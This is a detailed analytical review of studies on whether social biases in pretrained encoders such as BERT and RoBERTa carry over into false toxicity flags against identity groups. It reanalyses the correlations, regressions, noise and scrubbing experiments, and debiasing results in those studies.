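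### Fifteen static embeddings

Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested more models in an earlier study, *SOS*. They used 15 sets of static embeddings trained on sources that included news, Wikipedia, Twitter and the message boards 4chan and 8chan. For each set, they averaged the vectors of 279 swear words and computed the cosine similarity between this average and each identity term. They then rescaled the results within each set so that the lowest term scored 0 and the highest 1.

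Women, LGBTQ people and non-white ethnic groups together scored higher than their counterparts in 14 of the 15 sets, a statistically significant difference. In the 4chan and 8chan embeddings, terms for women averaged 0.880 and terms for men 0.699. The pattern is much clearer than in the encoders, but the two tests are too different to conclude that the encoders are less biased.

The team then froze each set of embeddings and trained two kinds of neural network on it to detect hateful tweets in four datasets. The eight correlations between the profanity scores and F1 were all positive, from 0.10 to 0.40, but none reached the 0.51 needed for statistical significance with 15 sets of embeddings. Across this and four other association measures, one of the 40 correlations was significant, and about two would be expected by chance. However, 15 sets are too few to rule out a moderate relation, because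 the true correlation would have to be about 0.67 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The rescaling may also hide a relation between profanity associations and F1. If three identity terms have cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with profanity in one set of embeddings and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in another, both sets get the scores 0, 0.5 and 1. The scores can show which groups a set of embeddings associates most with profanity, but they do not reliably show which set has stronger associations, and the correlation with F1 depends on that comparison.

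F1 is the wrong metric for studying false positives because a detector can have a high F1 while wrongly flagging many harmless comments about one small group. A learned association between that group and profanity might even raise F1 if most comments about the group are hateful.

### The link to fairness on Civil Comments

Elsafoury took the fairness measurements from a companion study, *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, in which Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) fine-tuned the same three encoders on Civil Comments, also known as the Jigsaw data. They measured the absolute gap between marginalised and non-marginalised groups in the false positive rate, the true positive rate and the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one.

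The original test set was unbalanced. For example, 27% of the comments about Black people were toxic, compared with 20% for white people and 7% for Asian people. The team therefore made a second, balanced test set by swapping identity words, so that each comment about one group also appeared in versions about the others. The thesis reports the correlations between four association measures and the fairness gaps on both sets. SEAT is the sentence version of WEAT. Each cell gives the result for the balanced set first and the original set second.

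| Association measure | False positive gap | True positive gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity score | 0.60 / 0.48 | 0.04 / −0.63 | 0.84 / 0.23 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.78 / −0.51 | 0.26 / 0.55 |
| StereoSet | −0.03 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.32 | −0.07 / −0.14 |
| SEAT | −0.49 / −0.75 | −0.59 / 0.15 | −0.59 / −0.34 |

Elsafoury concludes from the balanced results that the profanity association affects fairness. However, more biased encoders appear to make classifiers less fair when bias is measured with CrowS-Pairs, but fairer when it is measured with SEAT.

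Each of these correlations uses nine points, one for each combination of three encoders and three attributes (gender, race and religion). If the points were independent, a correlation would need to reach 0.67 to be significant. The profanity score's correlation with the AUC gap (0.84) is above this threshold, but its correlation with the false positive gap (0.60) is not. However, the points are not independent, because they come from only three encoders. Much of the 0.84 also comes from differences between attributes, which do not help a developer choose an encoder. On average, gender has the lowest profanity score and the smallest AUC gap, and race has the highest score and the largest gap.

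Comparing encoders within one attribute again leaves only three points, so the correlation must reach 0.997 to be significant. The correlation with the false positive gap, calculated from the published scores, is −0.59 for gender, 0.87 for religion and 0.999 for race. Only the correlation for race is significant, and it depends on gaps of 0.015, 0.003 and 0.008. Changing the last gap to 0.0085 would put the correlation below the threshold.

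The gaps are absolute values, so they do not show which group the classifier wrongly flags more often. The variances that Cao and colleagues correlated have the same limitation. The false positive gaps are also small, at most 2.1 percentage points.

Elsafoury reports that the study's correlations are not statistically significant, perhaps because there are so few data points. In *Thesis Distillation*, a summary of the thesis, Elsafoury (2023) calls the correlations with performance and fairness "mostly statistically insignificant" and recommends causal tests instead.

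### Removing profanity and balancing the comments

One causal test is to remove the association and see whether the classifier becomes fairer. Elsafoury tried to remove it with SentDebias, the projection method of Liang and colleagues. The directions to subtract were found using Wikipedia sentences that contained the 21 profane and 21 nice words. If this had removed the difference between profane and pleasant words, the scores should have moved towards 0.5. The table gives the scores before and after debiasing for all groups within each attribute.

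| Encoder | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.490 → 0.782 | 0.540 → 0.581 | 0.540 → 0.361 |
| RoBERTa | 0.470 → 0.734 | 0.490 → 0.285 | 0.580 → 0.438 |
| ALBERT | 0.440 → 0.639 | 0.570 → 0.504 | 0.520 → 0.485 |

The gender score rose sharply in all three encoders. Elsafoury counts every decrease as an improvement, including RoBERTa's fall to 0.285 on race, but six of the nine scores ended further from 0.5 than they began. StereoSet scores fell in every case, most to between 0.43 and 0.51. That could mean less stereotyping, but an encoder that had lost much of its ability to predict words would also score near 0.5. The paper does not report how well the encoders still predicted words.

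The SEAT scores stayed the same to three decimal places. SEAT uses the embeddings that the projection is supposed to alter, so the projection may not have been active during that test. Elsafoury's thesis suggests that the cause may be saving the debiased models and reloading them before measurement.

Elsafoury did not fine-tune encoders that lacked the profanity directions and then test their fairness, so the causal test remained incomplete. In the companion study, Elsafoury and colleagues did run this test on encoders from which they had removed gender, race or religion. The false positive gap for the matching attribute grew in six of nine cases, shrank in two and stayed the same in one. This count takes BERT's original gender gap as 0.008, because the 0.09 in one table appears to be a misprint. If the projection was lost when the models were saved, these changes may only be random variation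 between fine-tuning runs.

Changing the labelled comments had a more consistent effect. The team swapped identity words in the training data so that each group appeared in the same contexts, with the same share of toxic comments. This reduced the false positive gap in eight of nine cases. For religion, the gap fell from 0.010 to 0.002 in ALBERT, from 0.008 to 0.002 in BERT and from 0.022 to 0.001 in RoBERTa. It grew only for race in RoBERTa, from 0.003 to 0.018. Overall AUC rose slightly for all three encoders.

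This agrees with what Dixon and colleagues found when they balanced comments for an older kind of network, and it is better evidence than the team's correlations between imbalances in the training data and unfairness. Each correlation has only three points, one per attribute, and none of the 18 reaches 0.997. The experiment also has weaknesses. The swaps more than doubled the number of training comments, and the team made the balanced test set in the same way, so the classifiers were trained on the kind of comment used to test them. They might do less well on comments that imply identity, for example through a name, because the swaps changed only explicit identity words.

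## Negative sentiment in RoBERTa and false toxicity flags

The fairness correlations for profanity came from only three encoders. Steed and colleagues avoided this small sample by comparing 50 identity terms within one encoder, the base version of RoBERTa. They tested whether the terms RoBERTa links to negative words are also the ones that a toxicity classifier built on it wrongly flags. They then changed the pretrained model and the labelled comments separately to see which one the false flags depended on. Their study is the most direct test of whether negative sentiment in an encoder predicts false toxicity flags.

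### From a disability study to a sentiment score

The method comes from Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*. They gave BERT sentences such as "a deaf person is", followed by a blank, and took BERT's ten most probable words for the blank. They put each word into the sentence "A person is …" and rated it with a commercial sentiment model from Google. The result for each group is the share of words that produced a negative rating. The rated sentence leaves out the disability because the sentiment model was itself biased and gave lower ratings to sentences that mentioned one.

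The team also tested Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with a phrase such as "a deaf person", and recorded the change in the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows both results for some of the groups and includes only phrases that disability guidelines recommend.

| Group | Negative words from BERT | Change in toxicity score |
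|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 35% | −0.01 |
| Cerebral palsy | 34% | −0.02 |
| Blind | 29% | +0.04 |
| Deaf | 28% | +0.03 |
| Mental illness | 19% | +0.02 |
| Without a disability | 18% | 0.00 |
| Epilepsy | 16% | −0.01 |
| Down's syndrome | 9% | +0.02 |

Nine of the twelve disability categories drew more negative words than "a person without a disability", and three drew fewer. The most frequent negative word was "punished", which BERT proposed in 29% of the sentences, followed by "forbidden", "cursed" and "banned". These words mostly describe what other people do to someone, so the score is ambiguous in the same way as an association with violence. It rises whether a model presents a group as bad or as badly treated.

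The average changes in toxicity are small, but scores for some short sentences differ widely. Perspective gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that the training text partly explains this. In the Jigsaw comments, 21% of those that mention mental illness are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Comments that mention mental illness also mention homelessness, guns and drugs unusually often.

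The team did not test whether the two results are related. The correlation across the twelve disability categories, calculated from their tables, is −0.10, so BERT's negative words did not predict Perspective's scores. This is a rough estimate because the published changes are rounded to two decimals. It also does not test bias transfer, which would require measuring an encoder and then fine-tuning the same one. The team did not build the toxicity classifier on the BERT model they examined.

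Steed and colleagues did this with RoBERTa and a modified score, which they calculated in four steps:

1. Combine an identity term with a word for a person in a sentence with a blank, as in "gay people are …". Other templates use "my sibling", "my friend", "my parent", "my partner" and "my spouse".
2. Take the 20 words that RoBERTa considers most probable in the blank, and drop any that are identity terms themselves, such as "Latino".
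3. Rate the negativity of each remaining word with a sentiment classifier, which is another RoBERTa model, trained on tweets.
4. Average the ratings.

An invented example with four words instead of 20 shows the calculation. Suppose RoBERTa completes "gay people are" with "proud" (0.05), "here" (0.10), "sick" (0.90) and "hated" (0.95). The negative sentiment score is the average, 2.00 / 4 = 0.50. If it completes "Canadian people are" with "friendly" (0.02), "proud" (0.05), "here" (0.10) and "cold" (0.55), the score is 0.18.

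The twentieth word counts as much as the first, although RoBERTa may assign it a much lower probability. Some words that refer to groups, such as "Spanish", also remain in the lists, and the sentiment classifier may rate them as negative because of its own biases. Steed and colleagues suspect the effect is minimal, since a different measure of association gave similar results.

### The correlation across identity terms

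The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comment dataset from Dixon and colleagues and compared the false positive rate for each identity term with the overall rate. Across the 50 terms, the correlation between negative sentiment and false positive bias was 0.59. A correlation this large across that many terms is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.75.

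The correlation of 0.59 between terms is stronger than most of the correlations between encoders in the earlier studies. It helps a developer who has already chosen an encoder to guess whose comments the classifier will wrongly flag, while a correlation between encoders would help a developer choose an encoder. The sentiment score accounts for about 35% of the variation between terms, so it would identify some of the groups at risk and miss others.

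"Gay" and "homosexual" scored especially high on both measures. Most terms have similar false positive rates and a few have far higher ones, so these two words may account for much of the correlation. The paper does not report a rank correlation, which would show how well the scores order the other 48 terms.

### A shared cause

The correlation does not show that RoBERTa's associations cause the false flags, because both could have a shared cause, known as a confounder. People use "gay" as an insult both on the websites used to train RoBERTa and on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

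A researcher can look for confounding by comparing terms that are equally common in toxic comments. The table shows four imaginary terms and two possible outcomes.

| Term | Share of its comments that are toxic | Negative sentiment | False positives, outcome 1 | False positives, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 60% | 65% |
| B | 50% | 0.4 | 60% | 55% |
| C | 10% | 0.3 | 10% | 15% |
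| D | 10% | 0.2 | 10% | 5% |

Negative sentiment correlates strongly with false positives in both outcomes (0.89 and 0.96). In outcome 1, however, A and B have the same false positive rate despite their different sentiment scores, and so do C and D. The labelled comments fully explain these rates, so the sentiment score adds no information. In outcome 2, the term with the higher sentiment score in each pair has more false positives, so the score contains some information that the labelled comments do not.

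Regression makes the same comparison when no two terms match exactly. Steed and colleagues estimated

false positive rate = β₁ × (negative sentiment) + β₂ × (toxic share) + controls,

where the toxic share is the proportion of a term's mentions that occur in toxic comments. They report that 0.1 more negative sentiment, about one standard deviation, goes with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and that a toxic share 10% higher goes with a 6.3% higher rate. These are apparently percentage points, because their results table gives the false positive rate itself as the outcome.

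Both figures pool many altered versions of RoBERTa, including some to which the team had added random noise. The separate results look different:

| Version | 0.1 more negative sentiment | Toxic share 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RoBERTa | +5.9 points | +6.5 points |
| Noise added | +2.6 points | +5.6 points |
| Identity terms removed from labelled comments | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
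| No pretraining | +0.3 points | +4.3 points |

The two effects are almost equal in the unmodified model, which is the one a developer would normally use. The small figure in the last row is not statistically significant, as expected, because a model without pretraining fills the blanks at random and its sentiment scores should not predict anything.

The comparison also depends on how much the terms differ. A step of 0.1 is a typical difference in sentiment, but ten points may not be a typical difference in toxic share. Dixon and colleagues published frequencies for 13 terms, which give a toxic share of 3% for "bisexual" and 58% for "gay", with a standard deviation of about 17 points across the terms. If the other terms vary as much, a typical difference in toxic share goes with about 11 points more false positives, and a typical difference in sentiment with about 6. This supports the team's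 conclusion that the labelled comments matter more, but it does not make the sentiment score irrelevant.

Steed and colleagues go further and say that bias in the fine-tuning data explains most of the correlation between upstream and downstream bias. Their results for toxicity do not support this. If the toxic share explained the correlation, the coefficient for sentiment should shrink once the regression controls for that share (outcome 1 above). For unmodified RoBERTa, the coefficient was 0.569 without the toxic share and 0.568 with it. In their other task, predicting occupations from biographies, the corresponding coefficient went from 0.043 to −0.068. Their explanation therefore fits occupations much better than toxicity. It could still be right for toxicity if the toxic share is a poor measure of how people use a word.

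The evidence that sentiment adds explanatory power is also weaker than it looks. The regression's 315 rows cover only 45 terms, each in seven templates, and a term has the same false positive rate in all seven rows. The regression treats the rows as independent, so it overstates the precision of its estimates.

The team's alternative measure avoids this problem because it has one row per term. It masks the identity term in toxic and harmless template sentences and compares the probability RoBERTa assigns to the term in each kind. When the regression included the toxic share, the coefficient for this measure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant. The coefficient for the toxic share was 0.62 and clearly significant. With only 50 terms, the data are consistent with a moderate contribution from the encoder or with none.

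### Noise and no pretraining

A regression can only adjust for measured causes. Changing the pretrained model and repeating the fine-tuning avoids this limitation, because the labelled comments stay the same. Steed and colleagues made three such changes for the toxicity task. In two of them, they added random numbers to RoBERTa's embedding matrix, the vectors that represent its vocabulary, using a uniform distribution in one case and a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in the other. In the third, they started from random weights, with no pretraining. The table compares the results with those of unmodified RoBERTa, whose classifier had an accuracy of 94.3%.

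| Change | Accuracy | Correlation with original sentiment scores | Correlation with original false positive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 93.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 67.4% | −0.21 | 0.64 |

In each case the sentiment scores changed much more than the false positives. Without pretraining, the scores had no significant relation to the original ones, yet the classifier still tended to wrongly flag the same groups, so the labelled comments alone can produce much of the pattern. The typical bias shrank a little after all three changes, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

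The low accuracy of the model without pretraining makes this result hard to interpret. Steed and colleagues do not say which test set the 67.4% refers to. Only 9.6% of the ordinary test comments used by Dixon and colleagues are toxic, so a program that never flags anything would be right 90.4% of the time. It would score 50% on their template sentences, half of which are toxic. *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, reports accuracies for BERT of 95.9% on templates and 98.4% on ordinary comments. The 94.3% for unmodified RoBERTa is closer to the template figure, which suggests that Steed and colleagues also measured accuracy on templates.

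The model without pretraining is a poor classifier on both test sets. It had to learn English from about 100,000 comments, so it probably relies on single words and makes little use of context. Such a classifier will flag "gay" if most comments containing the word are toxic. The labelled comments are therefore enough to create the bias in a weak classifier, but they may not be its source in a strong one, which could have learned from the same comments that "I am a gay man" is harmless.

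The uniform noise is a better test because it hardly affected accuracy. It changed the sentiment scores considerably but left the false positives almost unchanged. But noise is a crude way to change an association, because RoBERTa uses the same embedding matrix to encode words and to predict them. Noise in that matrix can change which words the model predicts for a blank without changing what its other layers have learned about gay people. Fine-tuning may also reverse some of the noise's effects. A more natural experiment is to vary the pretraining itself, as a later study did by training BERT models from scratch.

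Steed and colleagues also remeasured the sentiment score in the fine-tuned toxicity classifier and found no relation between the new scores and the original ones (a coefficient of −0.004). Fine-tuning for toxicity doesn't involve filling in blanks, so the model may have lost the ability to do it. A developer who wants to use the score as a warning therefore has to compute it before fine-tuning.

### Classifiers that never saw the word

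The results so far suggest that the labelled comments affect the bias more than the pretrained model does. If so, fine-tuning on data without identity terms should remove the bias. Steed and colleagues tested this by deleting comments that mention the terms, which they call scrubbing. They deleted either all such comments or only the toxic ones. The table gives the correlation between the false positive bias of the resulting classifier and that of the original.

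| Comments deleted | Pretrained RoBERTa | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments with identity terms | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| All comments with identity terms | 0.93 | 0.09 |

With every mention of "gay" removed from its labelled examples, the pretrained classifier still treated the 50 terms almost exactly as before. It even classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. This bias must depend on something RoBERTa learned in pretraining. Steed and colleagues suggest that the word appears so often as an insult on the web that RoBERTa classifies sentences containing it as toxic. In the slides for their conference talk, they conclude that pretrained models "can still confer prejudices" and recommend careful selection of data for both pretraining and fine-tuning.

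The value of 0.09 adds little, because a model without pretraining starts with a random vector for each word, and that vector stays meaningless if the word never occurs in the fine-tuning data. The model's outputs for unfamiliar identity terms are therefore more or less arbitrary. The correlation of 0.93 is informative, and it comes from an accurate kind of classifier, but it shows only that the order and relative size of the biases persisted. It would be the same if every false positive rate had fallen by half.

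This result also affects how to interpret the regression. If the classifier is just as biased when trained without the comments that mention "gay", the share of those comments that were toxic cannot be the whole cause of the bias. That share must partly reflect a broader pattern in how people use the word, which RoBERTa had already learned from the web. Confounding can therefore exaggerate the influence of the labelled comments as well as the influence of the pretrained model.

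Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT, replacing the identity terms with a mask symbol instead of deleting comments. The average false positive rate on templates was 7.3% without masking and 7.7% with it. The classifier flagged practically every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". The problem was much smaller on real comments, where the false positive rate for "homosexual" was 8.2%. Template sentences may therefore greatly overstate how often such classifiers fail in use.

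Their explanation is that other words stand in for the missing term. During pretraining, BERT learns to predict "gay" from the words around it, and to predict those words from "gay". When the classifier learns that such neighbouring words are signs of toxicity, the lesson extends to "gay" even if the word itself is masked. To test this, the team also masked words that frequently occur in the same comments as an identity term. They chose the words by normalised pointwise mutual information,

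log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / (−log P(x, y)),

which is 1 for two words that always occur together, 0 for two that occur together as often as chance would predict, and close to −1 for two that almost never do.

Masking these words as well lowered the average false positive rate on templates to 1.8%, and on real comments from 3.6% to 1.7%. Accuracy rose slightly on templates and fell slightly on real comments. Masking 30% of all words at random had no such effect (7.7% on templates), so hiding words does not by itself explain the improvement. However, the words associated with "gay" include "sucks", "die" and several slurs, so the method may work partly by preventing the classifier from learning that these words are toxic, as well as by removing substitutes for the identity term.

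Under this explanation, pretraining links "gay" to insults, and the labelled comments train the classifier to treat insults as toxic. The classifier can then wrongly flag "gay" even if the word never appears in the labelled comments. The explanation also implies that a developer can reduce the bias by changing the labelled comments, even if the association remains in the encoder, as long as the change goes beyond the identity terms themselves.

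### What the title claims

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* tests a recognised method of reducing bias in the pretrained model on only one of its two tasks, although its title suggests a more general finding. The paper finds that SentDebias, the projection debiasing method of Liang and colleagues, did not help for occupations, but reports no results with it for toxicity. For toxicity, its claim about upstream mitigation rests on adding noise and on leaving out pretraining, and nobody would use either to make a classifier fairer.

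In the occupation task, the team multiplied the component that SentDebias subtracts by a factor γ:

h′ = h − γ (h · v) v.

Setting γ = 1 removes the embedding's component along the gender direction v, while γ = 50 reverses its sign and makes it 49 times as large. Even the larger change made little difference after fine-tuning. The gaps between biographies with "she" and "he" correlated at 0.96 with those of the unmodified model, and the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

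This is good evidence that projecting gender out of RoBERTa's word embeddings does not make an occupation classifier fairer. It does not show what would happen if the link between "gay" and negative sentiment were removed before training a toxicity classifier. The scrubbing result gives some reason to expect an effect, because the false flags persisted in a classifier that could not have learned about the word from labelled comments. Steed and colleagues did not fine-tune a debiased RoBERTa on scrubbed comments.

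### Mitigation in an earlier fine-tuning step

A different kind of upstream mitigation did carry over to later classifiers. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) first fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on identity terms. They then replaced the classification layer with a new one and fine-tuned the model on another dataset without the penalty.

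The penalty uses the importance of a word, φ(w, x), which is the change in the classifier's prediction when the word w is removed from the text x. Training minimises

classification loss + α × sum over identity terms w in x of φ(w, x)².

Suppose a classifier gives "I am a Muslim" a hate score of 0.7, but only 0.1 when the word "Muslim" is removed. The importance of "Muslim" is the difference, 0.6, and the penalty is α × 0.6², or 0.36α. The penalty falls only if the classifier's decision depends less on that word.

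The team used posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured the gap in false positive rates on Dixon and colleagues' templates by summing the differences between each term's rate and the overall rate. A lower sum is better.

| Final dataset | Earlier dataset | No earlier step | Earlier step, no penalty | Earlier step with penalty | Penalty in the final step |
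|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab | Other half of Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab | Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront | Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The penalty clearly helped when both rounds used posts from Gab. The evidence is weaker for rounds that used different datasets, where most of the improvement came from the additional training on hate speech. The gap on Gab fell from 20.0 to 14.0 without the penalty and to 12.2 with it, and the difference between 14.0 and 12.2 is small compared with the variation between training runs. A test on harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention social groups gave clearer support for the penalty. After training on Gab and then Stormfront, the classifier wrongly flagged 23.0% of these sentences without the penalty and 18.8% with it.

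The gap did not improve on Stormfront's own posts, though Jin and colleagues consider that measure less reliable because it uses far fewer examples. When they tried to reduce bias against identity terms and African American English together, the results depended on which datasets they combined. Applying the penalty in the final step worked much better on the templates in every case, but developers must repeat that work for each new classifier.

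These results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues because the two teams changed different things. Steed and colleagues used noise and projection to alter a pretrained model's general associations, so that a later classifier might inherit the improvement. Jin and colleagues changed how a model uses identity terms when it judges whether a text is hateful, and the later classifier had to make almost the same judgement. They found that, after the penalty, the encoder had little tendency to over-rely on these terms at the start of the second round, so later training was less likely to bring the bias back. Steed and colleagues regard the study as consistent with their own, since in both cases labelled examples partly overwrite what the pretrained model has learned.

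The amount of later training may matter too, because an earlier improvement has a better chance of surviving a short second round. Jin and colleagues used about 23,000 labelled posts from Gab or 8,000 from Stormfront in the second round, while Steed and colleagues used about 100,000 comments. A model that classifies by prompt has no second round of training.

Jin and colleagues also changed the pretrained model directly by setting the embeddings of the identity terms to zero before fine-tuning, which deleted whatever those vectors contained about each group. On Gab, the template gap fell from 20.0 to 12.0, about as much as with the penalty in an earlier step, and the share of *New York Times* sentences wrongly flagged fell from 28% to 17%. However, the classifier's F1 also fell, from 0.50 to 0.44. On Stormfront, the template gap shrank too, but the share of *New York Times* sentences wrongly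 flagged rose from 27% to 30%. Changing the pretrained model can therefore either reduce or increase false flags after fine-tuning.

Jin and colleagues did not measure negative sentiment or any other association in their encoders. An encoder trained with their penalty might still complete "gay people are" with "sick" and "hated" but give the word "gay" little weight when classifying a comment. The classifier would then be fairer with the same negative sentiment score, and a developer who relied on that score would reject an encoder that had become safer to use.

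## Pretraining data and model size in twelve BERT models

In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) pretrained BERT from scratch in four sizes on each of three collections of text. They measured the negative sentiment score of each of the twelve models and fine-tuned each one to detect toxicity.

### Training from scratch

Published encoders differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of pretraining text or model size. If a classifier built on RoBERTa wrongly flags fewer comments about gay people than one built on BERT, the reason could be RoBERTa's larger training text, its longer training or its different objective. Ali and colleagues kept the training objective and the number of training steps the same across their models, and gave models trained on the same collection the same text.

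| Model | Layers | Numbers per embedding | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mini | 4 | 256 | 11.3 million |
| BERT-Small | 4 | 512 | 29.1 million |
| BERT-Medium | 8 | 512 | 41.7 million |
| BERT-Base | 12 | 768 | 110.1 million |

The first pretraining collection was English Wikipedia, which editors moderate. The second was the English part of CC-100, a huge set of Common Crawl web pages that includes abusive text. The third combined the two, and training alternated between them after every update, so Wikipedia had far more influence than its size would give it.

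The labelled examples also stayed the same. The design's main weakness is that it includes only one model for each combination of size and pretraining text. A difference between two models could therefore be random variation between training runs, so only trends that recur across sizes or text collections provide much evidence.

### Negative sentiment by text and size

The negative sentiment score tended to rise with model size for all three collections. It was highest for models trained on Common Crawl, lower for the mixture and lowest for Wikipedia. The Common Crawl models often completed sentences about identity groups with "stupid", "sick" or "insane", and some produced "Muslim people are dangerous". The Wikipedia models typically produced negative words such as "wrong", "injured" and "wounded". "Injured" and "wounded" describe misfortune rather than fault, so the models' negative associations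 may differ in kind as well as in score.

To find the source, Ali and colleagues extracted the sentences that mention each group from both collections and rated them with the same sentiment classifier. For nearly every group, the sentences from Common Crawl were more negative. The classifier may be biased against some identity terms, but that bias would affect both collections, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. The sentiment of the training data matches that of the completions at the level of whole collections, but the team did not report whether the groups with the most negative sentences also had the most negative completions.

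A higher average score also doesn't necessarily mean more bias. The roughly 50 identity terms include "white", "male" and "straight", so the average rises if a model becomes more negative about people in general. The Wikipedia and Common Crawl models have no neutral baseline like the "person without a disability" that Hutchinson and colleagues used. A small, briefly trained model may also fill many blanks with common words that carry no sentiment, so part of the rise may just reflect a larger model's better vocabulary.

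The results differed for a measure of gender bias that compares how strongly a model links "he" and "she" with 28 occupations. The gap between the pronouns grew slightly with size in the Wikipedia models, seemed to shrink in the Common Crawl models and showed no consistent trend in the models trained on the mixture. A partial explanation is that masculine pronouns were relatively more common in Wikipedia for all ten occupations that the team lists, although the difference was significant only for "teacher" and "professor". A developer who wanted the less biased text would therefore choose Wikipedia by the earlier measure, but might choose Common Crawl for larger models by the gender measure.

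### False positives by size

After fine-tuning, larger models had a lower median false positive rate across identity terms, whatever their pretraining data. The variance between terms was also lower in larger models. But "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" had unusually high rates at every model size and with every pretraining dataset.

Ali and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. One is that small models rely more on shortcuts. For instance, BERT models tend to predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share many words. The largest BERT was 23 percentage points more accurate than the smallest on a test designed to expose this shortcut. A small toxicity classifier might likewise treat an identity term as a sign of abuse, while a larger one takes account of the rest of the sentence. The team did not test this explanation directly.

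Their other explanation is that error-based fairness measures tend to improve as accuracy does. Arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Let F be the average false positive rate over equally common terms. No rate can be below zero, so no term can be more than F below the average. The distances above the average add up to the same total as those below it, so the average distance from F cannot exceed 2F. This limit is 20 percentage points if F is 10%, but only 2 points if F is 1%, however unfairly the classifier's errors are distributed.

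An average rate of 1% across 50 terms can include a large outlier, because one term can have a rate of 50% if the other 49 have a rate of zero.

No such limit applies to negative sentiment. A better language model reproduces the patterns of its training text more faithfully, including insults, and pretraining does not penalise it for that. A toxicity classifier is trained to tell harmless sentences from toxic ones, and a more capable encoder helps it do so. Greater capability can therefore raise the sentiment score while lowering the false positive rate.

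### Average bias and the ranking of groups

An association score can be a poor guide to choosing an encoder and still show whose comments a classifier will wrongly flag, as in this invented example:

| Group | Small model: sentiment | Small model: false positives | Large model: sentiment | Large model: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 10% | 0.30 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 20% | 0.40 | 3% |
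| C | 0.40 | 30% | 0.50 | 14% |
| Average | 0.30 | 20% | 0.40 | 6% |

The small model has better averages but makes more than three times as many errors. Within each model, though, the sentiment score ranks the groups perfectly.

In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, the sentiment score was a misleading guide for choosing an encoder. Models trained on Wikipedia had the lowest scores, and smaller models tended to score lower than larger ones, yet the smaller models had higher false positive rates. The pretraining text clearly affected the sentiment scores, but the team reports no corresponding advantage for Wikipedia in false positives.

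The score also did not identify the groups most at risk. The terms that most often had unusually negative completions were "elderly", "deaf" and "Muslim", none of which is among the three outliers in false positives. In Steed and colleagues' results for RoBERTa, by contrast, "gay" and "homosexual" scored especially high on both measures. Ali and colleagues do not report a correlation across terms, so the score may still have ranked the remaining terms reasonably well. The two studies differ in the encoder, the length of pretraining and the fine-tuning data, any of which could account for the disagreement.

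### The source of the outliers

Ali and colleagues attribute the three outliers to the fine-tuning data. Citing the regression by Steed and colleagues, they suggest that "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" probably appear disproportionately in toxic sentences. This is correct for comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word frequencies published by Dixon and colleagues imply that 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, as are about 48% of those containing "queer" and 38% of those containing "homosexual". These are the highest shares among the 13 terms listed, followed by 24% for "lesbian".

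But only Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on those comments. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned on the artificial template sentences, which Dixon and colleagues had written as a test set. They used 75% of the 89,000 sentences for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. Because the templates combine every identity term with the same phrases, no term should be more common in toxic sentences than any other.

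*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) confirms this balance for the original set of 77,000 sentences. We can check the figure for "gay" using one of the paper's experiments. The word occurs in 1,514 sentences, and 1,136 were left after the team deleted half of the harmless ones. The team therefore deleted 378, so about 757 sentences, or half of the total, were originally harmless.

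Conversation AI's documentation does not give the balance of the later 89,000-sentence version. That version also comes from templates, so a large imbalance for just these three terms is unlikely. A random split into training and test sentences would not create one either, because it would typically change a term's toxic share by less than one percentage point.

The explanation therefore fails unless the larger set has an undocumented imbalance. A classifier trained on data where "gay" appears equally often in toxic and harmless sentences cannot learn from those frequencies that the word signals toxicity. The association more likely comes from pretraining. This would fit Steed and colleagues' earlier finding that RoBERTa's false flags persisted after they had deleted every labelled comment with an identity term. It would also support the weaker form of the bias transfer hypothesis, which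 does not require the measured associations to be the cause.

Pretraining does not yet fully explain the outliers. The models trained only on Wikipedia had the same ones, although encyclopedia articles presumably seldom use "gay" as an insult. Articles about gay people often discuss hatred and persecution, so an encoder might link "gay" with those subjects, but Ali and colleagues did not examine this. They could have tested the role of pretraining by fine-tuning a BERT with random weights on the same templates. If "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" were no longer outliers, pretraining would be the cause.

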